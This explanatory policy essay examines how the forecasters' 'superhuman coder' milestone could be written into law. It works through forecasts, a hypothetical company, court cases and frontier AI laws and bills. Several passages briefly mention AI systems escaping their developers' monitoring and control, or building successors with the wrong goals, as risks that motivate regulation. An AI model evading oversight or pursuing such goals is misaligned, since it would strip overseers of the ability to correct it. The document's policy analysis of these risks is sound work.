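# Turning the superhuman coder milestone into a legally administrable test

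## What is a superhuman coder, and why might a law refer to one?

A superhuman coder is a hypothetical AI system that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and much more cheaply. The term comes from forecasting, not law, and reached a wide audience through *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, a company automates its coding in 2027 and uses this to speed up its research. Within about a year, it has AI that far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task.

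The idea has since entered policy debate. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. A law that answered such a request would need a trigger, meaning a fact that brings a legal duty or power into effect once an official establishes it. "AI can now do the coding at an AI company" is an obvious candidate, but it is hard to specify what would make that statement true.

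A *model*, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, is the trained program at the core of an AI system. It takes in text and produces text, including computer code. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. With a scaffold, a model can work as an *agent*, which opens files, runs programs, reads the error messages and tries again. *Compute* is processing power, which AI companies ration among training models, running experiments and serving customers. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable models of its day.

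A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. One example is RE-Bench, in which agents attempt engineering problems from AI research. Human experts reach a median score of 0.66 after eight hours. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), an appendix to *AI 2027*, reports that the best AI score in April 2025 was about 0.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that score with a scaffold that let it make several attempts and kept the best one, so the score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

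### The definition in numbers

Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder as a system that can handle "any coding tasks that the best AGI company engineer does", but much faster and at lower cost. An AGI company is one trying to build artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do almost everything a person can. They also define the milestone numerically. The company could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would, on average, finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

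To reach the milestone, a company with 1,000 research engineers would have to be able to run 30,000 agents at once on 5% of its compute. Each agent would need 20 minutes for a task that takes the company's best engineer ten hours. If the work divided cleanly, the agents together would do as much coding as 900,000 engineers of that ability.

Speed here means time to a finished task, so an agent that writes code no faster than a person could still qualify if it makes no false starts. The agents must also be able to work in every specialty that the company's researchers cover. Lifland and Jurkovic include writing the code for an experiment, but not coming up with the experiment or ranking it against others. They guessed that the first superhuman coder would have at least the research judgement of a middling frontier researcher, but they did not require it.

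The forecasters disagreed about when such a system would arrive. Jurkovic's median was 2028, Lifland's was 2030, and that of FutureSearch, a forecasting group that co-wrote the document, was 2033. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained the difference in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. He argued that an AI might do very well on eight-hour problems and still be unable to change 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000, or to work from a vague brief without automatic tests to check its code. The lack of feedback was the biggest source of disagreement and added 14 months to FutureSearch's estimate. Schwarz also doubted that the price of running models would fall roughly 50-fold a year, as the other forecasters assumed. FutureSearch expected closer to tenfold.

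### The switch to "automated coder"

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project changed its headline milestone to the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. For its calculations, the *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this as an AI that, working alone on 5% of the company's compute, gets as much done as the human coders would without AI. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone more plainly as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

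The forecasters explained the switch in a footnote, saying that the automated coder has "a weaker efficiency requirement". It drops the multiples of 30, so for the company with 1,000 engineers, the requirement falls from the output of 900,000 of the best engineers to the output of the 1,000 it already employs. Lifland still describes the superhuman coder as only "somewhat stronger", which is consistent with such a large drop if costs fall quickly. In April 2025 Lifland estimated that going from human cost and speed to the thirtyfold figures would take about seven months of progress at the 2024 rate, with an 80% range from one month to four years. A statute that named one milestone when its drafters meant the other could therefore take effect a few months or several years earlier or later than they intended.

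The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, and the forecasts then gradually moved earlier through 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave the group's last separate dates for the automated coder. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gave dates for a further milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which can replace a company's human researchers as well as its coders.

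| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Medians: Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030, FutureSearch 2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median: Kokotajlo mid-2028 (previously late 2029) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: likely during 2027 |

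A superhuman AI researcher must also be able to do all the coding, so the November forecast implies an automated coder by the end of 2027. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

These dates depend heavily on judgement. In August Kokotajlo supposed that AI was making engineers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over unaided work, and that the automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 19. If the gain doubles every five months, reaching 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which is 21 months and gives May 2028. The same calculation gives May 2029 if the starting speed-up is 1.2, the top of the range that the evaluation organisation METR had measured (METR thought its own figures were too low). The December model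 was even more sensitive. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), one setting in it could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A legislature that wants to act at the milestone would therefore do better to describe the event than to pick a year.

### Why coding might matter so much

An AI researcher has an idea for a better training method, writes the code to try it, runs the experiment and decides what to do next. Fist and colleagues divide the necessary abilities into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth trying. The AI Futures Project estimates that more human labour currently goes into coding than into choosing experiments. If AI takes over the coding, the same researchers can test more ideas, and the next model may arrive sooner and be even better at coding. Eli Lifland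 says in an interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that this loop drives the whole AI 2027 scenario.

There is now some evidence of the loop at work. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, the forecasters estimate that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. One researcher told METR that coding an idea and getting the experiment to run used to take a day or two, and that AI made it worth trying several more ideas. Another handed agents ten ideas at a time. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives these details and notes that Anthropic removed from the public version most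 of the evidence that METR thought most useful for judging its main conclusions. Outsiders can check the faster improvement against a published curve, but they mostly have to trust METR on the share due to AI.

Sceptics reply that code is only one of the things research needs. Suppose an experiment takes two days to write and eight days to run. Writing it 30 times faster would cut the total by only about a fifth, to a little over eight days. The company can run more experiments side by side only if it has enough chips. Fist and colleagues add that good ideas may become harder to find, that training data may run short, and that skill on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to messier ones. Judgement could also lag. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can already often complete very large software projects if the results are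 easy to check, yet its author put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%.

The forecasters concede much of this. In their model, further gains in coding matter less and less as experiments use up the available compute. When they rebuilt the model in December 2025, they found that the old one had neglected diminishing returns to research and omitted experiment compute. Such corrections account for up to three of the five years by which the model's median date for the superhuman coder moved back. They also think a company with abundant coding labour could turn to research that needs fewer chips, which would ease the compute limit somewhat.

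The corrected model then proved too cautious. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. AI's judgement may not lag far behind its coding. Fist and colleagues cite an open-ended safety research project on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. But they also note that independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up across the field as of August.

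The sceptics' argument is strongest against the claim that coding automation leads straight to runaway progress, but much weaker against treating it as a warning, which requires only that automation make faster progress more likely. A more serious worry for lawmakers seems to be that a law that waited until engineers were no longer needed could respond late. If METR is right, AI had already raised the pace of progress by some 70% at a company that still employed human engineers.

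### What a trigger could set in motion

A government might want a warning of much faster AI progress because of three dangers that Fist and colleagues describe. Models could gain abilities useful for attacks, for instance with engineered viruses, before anyone has built defences. Companies could lose the ability to monitor and control their own systems. One company could also pull far ahead of everyone else with models that it uses only internally. Fist and colleagues call these risks plausible and hard to evaluate. They propose an if-then approach in which crossing a threshold shifts talent and compute from the riskiest automated research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely.

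The mildest duty a trigger could impose is notifying the government. If an official wrongly decides that a company has met the trigger, the company writes an unnecessary report and discloses some secrets to people who should keep them confidential. If the official wrongly decides that it has not, the government may learn of a superhuman coder only when its products appear, because the company would have the system internally first. Mandatory outside testing is more burdensome. Testers need staff time, compute and access to an unreleased model, and a leak could help competitors. But even an unnecessary test ends within weeks or months, and it provides information that can correct the original mistake.

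A rule might instead limit a company's internal use of AI, for example by capping the compute it devotes to automated research or forbidding agents to start training runs without human approval. If the rule were applied by mistake, the company's engineers would lose tools they use every day while its rivals kept theirs. Fist and colleagues warn against measures that systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, and a limit that depended on a company's own candid test results could have that effect.

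A pause is the measure that would do the most harm if wrongly imposed or wrongly withheld. An unnecessary pause would delay the benefits of the next models, including medical treatments, and might make it hard for a government to impose another. Lifland and colleagues, who call for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown, fear that a company that doesn't pause, and lets an AI with the wrong goals build its successors, may have no later chance to correct the mistake.

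Let F be the harm done by acting when the line has not been crossed, and M the harm done by failing to act when it has. As a rule of thumb, acting is better when the probability of a crossing exceeds F/(F + M). If a missed notice does 99 times as much harm as a needless one, any chance above 1% justifies requiring notice. If a needless pause would do as much harm as a missed one, the official should order a pause only if a crossing is more likely than not. The forecasters and their critics disagree about M for a pause, so they will disagree about how much proof to require even when they accept the same test result. A statute can avoid part of this dispute by requiring notice and testing at an early, rough sign of coding automation and keeping the heavier measures for stronger evidence.

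## Why can the forecasters' definition not simply be enacted?

Even a law that required only notice would need wording that an official, a company and a judge could apply to the same facts with the same result. A test is *administrable* if an official can apply it to real cases with predictable results and at acceptable cost, and a court can review what the official did. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote their definition of the superhuman coder to forecast when one would arrive, and each of its main terms has at least two sensible readings.

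A hypothetical company, Alder, has 1,000 research engineers and a new coding system. In trials, the system completes 98% of the tasks that Alder's engineers set it, at 40 times the speed of the best of them. But it can't debug Alder's training cluster, the linked chips on which the company trains its models. When a training run stalls because one chip is producing wrong numbers without raising an error, a few specialists find the fault within a day or so, but the system never does. Whether Alder has built a superhuman coder depends on how one reads each term of the definition.

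### The definition term by term

If "any" coding task means every coding task, failing on cluster faults is enough to disqualify the system. If it means whatever task one happens to pick, a system that fails one time in fifty seems good enough. The forecasters' numerical version gives some support to both readings, since it refers to speed "on average" but also requires the agents to work in every researcher's specialty. Even the 98% is open to dispute. If cluster faults make up 2% of the tasks but take 15% of the engineers' working hours, the system has mastered only 85% of the work as measured by hours.

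Alder might reply that fixing the cluster is not a "coding task". Its specialists edit scripts, but they also read hardware logs, telephone the chip supplier and swap cables. The system passes if coding means only writing and changing software, because the failure then falls outside the test, but it fails if coding means whatever software engineers at an AI company do. The forecasters' definition excludes choosing experiments but doesn't mention keeping the machines running.

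The "best engineer" could mean the person with the best overall record. That person may never have worked on the cluster and may also be unable to fix it, in which case the system can do everything its human comparator can. If the law instead compares the system with the best engineer for each task, the system fails because the cluster specialists outperform it. Existing measurements don't resolve this, because they mostly use a weaker comparator. FutureSearch points out in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that METR's software tasks reflect the work of "competent" people, not that of the best person at a leading company.

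"Faster" is ambiguous, because whether a system meets the 30-fold threshold can depend on how its speed is averaged. Suppose that each task takes the best engineer ten hours, and that the system does nine tasks in ten at 44 times that speed and the tenth at four times. The average of the ratios is (9 × 44 + 4)/10 = 40, which passes. But the engineer needs 100 hours for ten such tasks and the system needs about 4.5, so over the whole batch it is only 22 times as fast, which fails. A legal test would also have to specify how to count the hours the system spends on a cluster fault that it never fixes.

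The same trouble arises with "cheaper". Lifland and Jurkovic took the requirement to be that AI is 30 times cheaper than the best human researchers. In April 2025, they judged from METR's data that AI was already about 30 times cheaper than people on the median task, but perhaps only five to ten times cheaper on average. If Alder's costs are distributed the same way, its system would pass if the test used the median but fail if it used the mean.

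The phrase "can do" doesn't specify how often a system must succeed or how many attempts it gets. Suppose Alder's 98% success rate allows ten attempts at each task, with automatic checks to pick out the one that works, and that Alder gets 70% of tasks right on the first attempt. The forecasters' intermediate milestones use 80% reliability, which Alder would meet only with retries.

The forecasters also disagree about how long a task the system must handle. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would need to succeed at tasks that take people ten years, on an extended version of METR's task suite. Jurkovic's was six weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and describe the automated coder in the same words, but Lifland wrote in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that Kokotajlo's figure for it was one year and his own was 125 years. He attributed the gap to how much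 reliability each thinks is necessary, and partly to how to count the hours when many people share a task.

### Why the company matters as well as the model

The numerical version's compute clause requires a company to be able to run 30 agents per research engineer on 5% of its compute, which sets a minimum ratio of chips to research engineers. If a company has C chips and E research engineers, and each agent occupies one chip, the condition is 0.05C ≥ 30E, or at least 600 chips for every research engineer. The three invented companies below all run the same model.

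| Company | Chips | Research engineers | Agents it can run on 5% | Agents it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | Met |
| Birch | 200,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | Not met |
| Cedar | 200,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 6,000 | Met |

Without any change to its AI, Birch would cross the line if it bought enough chips or dismissed enough engineers. Alder could drop back below the line by hiring 700 more research engineers or giving 700 existing employees that title.

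The clause makes sense in a forecast, since a model speeds up research only to the extent that its owner has the resources to run it. In a statute, it would tie the trigger to one company's use of one model. The official would need Alder's chip count and staff list, and could not tell whether the trigger had been met by testing the model alone.

### What forecasters can tolerate

These problems matter less to forecasters, who can disagree about whether the milestone arrived in March or September and publish both views without legal consequences. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that the automated coder milestone depends on a choice about layoffs that no company actually faces, so nobody can observe what a company would choose. One of the forecasters conceded the weakness and asked for a better idea, adding that the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. In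 *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research expects some predictions about automation to be messy and slow to settle, particularly on public evidence if a company keeps its strongest systems private. A forecaster can wait for that evidence, but an official who has to decide whether a duty has begun can't wait long.

Prediction markets are closer to law, because someone eventually has to rule on the outcome. On Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts mostly with play money, one user turned the coding milestone into a question with a deadline of January 2027, *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* (2025). Under the original criteria, the answer would be no if anyone could give a repeatable demonstration of even one economically valuable coding task that a person can do and AI cannot. After a trader objected that a coder's job involves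 more than individual tasks, the creator announced that the AI would instead have to be able to replace any human developer in all their technical work, from designing systems to monitoring them, except for work specific to AI research. The trader thought this was the right decision, but different from what the original criteria had implied.

Alder's system would fail the original test because of the training cluster. It might pass the revised test, which exempts work specific to AI research, since repairing a training cluster is arguably such work. The exemption also excludes the work that Lifland and Jurkovic's numerical definition covers.

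A second question on the site, *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?*, ended in a dispute. The criteria described taking a plain-language description, editing the code, writing tests, submitting the changes and revising them with a manager. In January 2026 the creator resolved the question as no, saying it wasn't useful to give Anthropic's coding agent a junior developer's workload and then just review the results. A trader objected that this was not the published test. The creator replied that traders had had almost four years to ask for clarification. Alder and the government would have the same dispute, with Alder's lawyers taking the trader's side.

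### Rules, standards and what they cost

Legislators could try to write all the answers down in advance, or they could leave them to judgement. The content of a *rule*, such as a speed limit, is set before people act, while the content of a *standard*, such as reasonable care, is settled afterwards, when an official or judge applies it to a case. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared their costs. A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to work out the answer beforehand. A standard costs more to use, because each company has to guess what the adjudicator will decide, and the adjudicator then has to decide each case. Rules therefore tend to be cheaper overall when the same question comes up often.

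On drafting and application costs alone, a detailed rule is cheaper than a general standard when the total it saves across decisions, before it goes out of date, exceeds the extra cost of writing it. Suppose that building a task suite and paying engineers to attempt it costs $20 million more than writing a standard, such as a sentence about superhuman coding, and that the suite saves $500,000 in experts and lawyers at each decision. The suite recovers its extra cost after 40 decisions. Five companies with four new models each per year would need only 20 decisions a year, so if the suite goes out of date within a year, the standard is cheaper.

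Mistakes can easily cost more than these sums. A needless pause at Alder might cost more than the whole suite. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires, which favours rules. But rules also produce mistakes. A 95% pass mark on a fixed suite would cover a system that is good at the suite and little else, and it would exclude one that scores 94% and already does most of its company's engineering. Every numerical line has this defect. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, observe that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is no less arbitrary than one of 66, and that governments manage to set limits anyway.

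*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that regulators more often base thresholds on computing power, revenue or spending. Weil and colleagues consider compute thresholds clear and hard to evade. They think capabilities correspond more closely to risk but are harder to define and measure.

In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow again distinguishes how much detail a law contains from when it acquires that detail. A legislature can therefore enact a fairly loose standard and have an agency turn it into a detailed rule before any company has to obey it. The standard alone might be enough for a duty to notify, because a company in doubt can send the notice, but a duty to pause needs the detailed rule.

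### What American courts would ask

The US Constitution requires rules to be clear enough to give fair notice of what they prohibit. *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012) concerned two broadcasts with brief swearing and one with seven seconds of nudity. At the time they aired, a key consideration in the commission's guidance was whether a programme dwelt on such material. The commission later decided that a fleeting moment could be enough, applied the new policy to the old broadcasts, and fined 45 stations $27,500 each for the nudity. The Supreme Court set the orders aside because the broadcasters had not had fair notice.

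Under the same opinion, a regulation is vague when it is "unclear as to what fact must be proved", not merely when a fact is hard to prove. Establishing whether Alder's system completes 95% of a named task suite could take weeks, but everyone would know what had to be proved. If the test were "any coding task", they would first have to agree on what to prove.

Businesses get less protection from vague laws than individuals facing prosecution. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc* (1982), a shop challenged a local law that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that businesses can be expected to consult the relevant legislation before they act and may be able to ask officials what it means. The shop's owner had asked the village attorney for guidance, but then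 sued without applying for a licence or using the village's formal procedure for clarifying the law. The Court added that a business challenging such a law as a whole must show that it is vague in all its applications. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, explains that courts review criminal statutes and laws that threaten constitutional rights more strictly than civil and economic ones.

The forecasters' definition would therefore probably survive a challenge to the definition as a whole if it led only to civil duties, because a system that could do everything, including the cluster work, would clearly qualify. Alder's system is a disputed case, so Alder would have a better argument that the law gave it no fair notice. That argument would be stronger still if its executives faced prison.

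Congress could instead have an agency supply the detail. It would have to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, which has rarely been difficult. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court accepted an instruction to set air-quality limits at the level "requisite to protect the public health". An instruction to identify the point at which automated coding substantially speeds up AI development would probably be enough too. But *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency uses a power of vast economic and political significance, so an agency could hardly use a general power to collect reports to order a pause.

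The agency would also have to explain each decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned an agency's withdrawal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts. That agency had found fault with the belts and dropped the whole requirement without considering whether to require airbags alone. If an official declared that Alder had reached the threshold but ignored the evidence about the cluster, a court could strike down the decision as arbitrary for much the same reason.

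Courts defer more to agencies on technical predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a nuclear regulator had assumed, for licensing purposes, that permanently stored waste would release nothing harmful into the environment, while acknowledging that this was uncertain. The Supreme Court let the assumption stand and said that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions, within its expertise, at the frontiers of science. An agency could rely on this decision to defend its estimate that a given score means faster AI research.

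The agency could not expect courts to defer to its reading of the statute. For 40 years, under a doctrine known as *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that, and judges now decide for themselves what the words mean. If Congress enacted only the phrase "any coding task", a judge would choose between the readings above, perhaps after several newer models had been released. But Congress can still delegate the power to define a term, for example by adding "as defined by the agency in regulations" to the phrase "superhuman coder". A court would then check only that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly.

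European Union law reaches a similar result through the principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and precise and their effects foreseeable, above all when they impose burdens. Here too, courts expect more of businesses. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that a law can be foreseeable even if a company needs professional advice to understand it. The limits on delegation look stricter on paper, because the EU treaties allow the legislature to give the European Commission power to supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. The Commission could probably choose the task suite, but the law itself would have to contain the decision to regulate automated coding at all.

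### Patent law's imaginary engineer

A law can rest on an imaginary human, as US patent law does. An inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art", meaning a typical worker in the field. This person is assumed to know all the relevant earlier work, which no real engineer does. The phrase has been in the statute since 1952, and the Supreme Court was already comparing inventions with the work of an ordinary mechanic in an 1851 case about doorknobs. Patent examiners now use the comparison on hundreds of thousands of applications a year.

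*Graham v. John Deere* (1966) sets out how to decide whether an invention was obvious. The decision-maker establishes what earlier work had disclosed, how the invention differs from it, and what level of skill was ordinary in the field. Evidence of ordinary skill includes the education of people who work in the field, the problems they usually meet and the pace of innovation. The two sides might agree that the ordinary practitioner is an engineer with a master's degree and two years' experience. The decision-maker then judges whether the invention would have been obvious to this person. Other facts can inform that judgement, such as whether rivals had tried and failed to solve the same problem.

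Several things make patent law's ordinary-skill test manageable. There is plenty of evidence of ordinary skill in job advertisements, textbooks and the testimony of people who have it. Courts mostly compare documents, because the applicant has to describe the invention in writing and the earlier work has a date. They can also draw on a great many past cases, and since 1982 a single specialised court has heard nearly all the appeals. The burden of proof often settles close cases, since anyone who challenges a granted patent in court must prove it invalid by clear and convincing evidence. Patent lawsuits are still slow, expensive and hard to predict, but a wrong answer usually affects only one patent.

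A coding trigger would have few cases and little precedent to draw on, and a wrong answer could halt a company's research. The "best engineer" is also much harder to document than an ordinary one. There may be only one such person, who works for the company under investigation and could resign at any time.

A testing body, however, can hire 50 real engineers, give them the same tasks as the AI and time them, whereas a patent court can't ask a real engineer to forget the invention and see whether it occurs to them. The part of patent law worth borrowing is thus the ordinary comparator, which here could be an engineer with five years' experience at a frontier developer. A drafter who still wanted a superhuman system could require it to beat that engineer by a wide margin.

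### A checklist for drafters

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that a duty to report a capability should define both the exact capability and the evaluations that detect it, and that no existing precedent does so well enough. A numerical threshold also needs a method of measurement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises an Anthropic threshold for AI research because it is precise about how much acceleration counts but doesn't indicate how the company will measure it. Stating the law's purpose also helps, since a court will look to it when the text doesn't settle a case. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend designing them around a clearly stated policy outcome.

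The last column below follows from the cases above. Congress itself should decide whom the law covers and what the law can require of them, and should expressly delegate the technical definitions.

| The law must state | Otherwise this stays open | Best place |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose of the trigger | Whether a system that can't mend a cluster still poses the danger | Statute |
| Who or what crosses the line: a model, a company, or a company using a model | Whether Alder and Birch get different verdicts on the same AI | Statute |
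| The task suite and reference codebases, and how much each task counts | Whether cluster repair is coding, and whether it weighs 2% or 15% | Agency rule |
| The human comparator and how testers recruit the people | Whether one resignation can move the line | Type in statute, details in agency rule |
| The scaffold, the number of attempts and any human help | Whether ten tries count as one success | Agency rule |
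| The pass rate and the allowance for error | Whether 94% is a failure or a near tie | Agency rule |
| The formulas for speed and cost, including unfinished tasks | Whether the system is 40 times as fast or 22 | Agency rule |
| The testing body and its access to systems that the company uses only internally | Whether anyone outside can check the result | Statute |
| The legal consequence and the date it begins | Whether a score leads to a notice or a pause | Statute |
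| Who hears disputes, by what deadline, who has to prove what, and whether the duty applies meanwhile | Whether Alder can keep going until the last appeal | Statute |
| Who may revise the test, and how | Whether next year's models face last year's tasks | Power in statute, revisions by agency rule |

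## How do current laws, bills and company policies word this kind of threshold?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and the European Union use computing power, revenue or official designation to determine who is regulated. None uses coding ability as a trigger, and they largely leave companies to define which abilities are dangerous. Several US bills of 2026 mention AI that speeds up AI research, but none specifies how much of a speed-up counts. The wording closest to the superhuman coder milestone is in AI companies' own safety policies.

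### Laws that count operations

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), including those used in later fine-tuning. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each doing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 46 days. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. An official can check both the operation count and the revenue from company records without testing the model.

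The model's abilities matter only if they create a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crim​e that the AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that evades its developer's or user's control. Automating AI research isn't on the list, so a company that built a superhuman coder would not have to report that fact as such.

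Two of the duties on large developers come close, however. These developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a company put a threshold for automated AI research in that framework, California could therefore enforce it. The company could also change the threshold, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

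New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law and gave it the same list of dangers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states use revenue only to identify large developers. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

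The EU's AI Act defines its threshold by capability but relies on compute in practice. It puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the comparison is with other AI rather than humans. Because that definition is hard to apply on its own, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model is an exception.

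The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute figure. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The only number in the annex concerns reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model. A coding law could use a similar presumption, treating a high score on a task suite as crossing the threshold unless the company proved otherwise. This would at least establish who has the burden of proof.

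The binding articles of the EU AI Act don't mention automated AI research, although the preamble lists models "training other models" as a possible risk. The Act's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI as a possible cause of a loss of human control. It also includes the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider. Signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must define measurable tiers for each serious risk, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. An EU official can therefore ask a signatory how it defines its tiers, but each company sets its own.

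### What the bills of 2026 would add

The most direct wording is in the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. A company would have to report evidence that its model can "materially accelerate or automate" the research, development, evaluation, engineering or improvement of advanced AI. The report would be due within seven days after the company knew, or reasonably believed, that this had happened. The clause would cover models a company uses only internally as well as released ones, because it doesn't distinguish between them. The maximum penalty is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a report 30 days late could cost up to $60 million.

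Several conditions narrow this duty. The Secretary of Commerce must first have designated the model under regulations that set "capability or other thresholds". The company must also know or reasonably believe that the development could have serious implications for national security or public safety. And the model must have shown the ability "when unprompted". Read literally, this would exclude an agent that an engineer has told to speed up a training run, and companies mostly use coding agents by giving them such instructions. Alder's system could then replace nearly every engineer in the company without becoming reportable. The drafters may have meant "without step-by-step guidance", but the bill doesn't define "unprompted".

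"Materially" has no number attached either. METR estimated that AI had raised the pace of Anthropic's progress by about 70%. If that is right, Anthropic would probably have something to report already, unless the word "unprompted" exempts it. A threshold this imprecise suits a duty to notify better than a pause, and the bill largely rules out using it for a pause. Governments could not use the information a company reports to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. But they could still use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety, and an official might argue that ordering a pause was such a response.

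The bill would give the Secretary 180 days to write the regulations and instruct the department to minimise unnecessary ambiguity. The deadline may be optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed. If coding automation took as long to define, there would be no settled definition until the early 2030s.

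The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would require measurement but set no threshold. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, to assess trends in AI's ability to do AI research autonomously. NIST tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. The bill would forbid NIST from signing such an agreement unless the testing covered this ability and the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much it had used AI to build the model. The disclosure could include figures the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much work AI did without human review, and the method behind the estimate.

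Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced the bill with a Republican colleague. His office's stated reason is that the most advanced systems at AI companies "are not always the ones the public sees". But a company that signed no agreement would have nothing to disclose. The bill's main value for a later trigger is the record it would build, because an official who wanted to know whether a company's research had doubled in speed would need figures from before the change, which no test can produce afterwards.

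The other three bills are broader. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June draft that also had titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That draft would have covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk, like California's, includes a model that evades its developer's control. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July version, but Representative Lori Trahan has since issued a revised version without a Republican co-lead.

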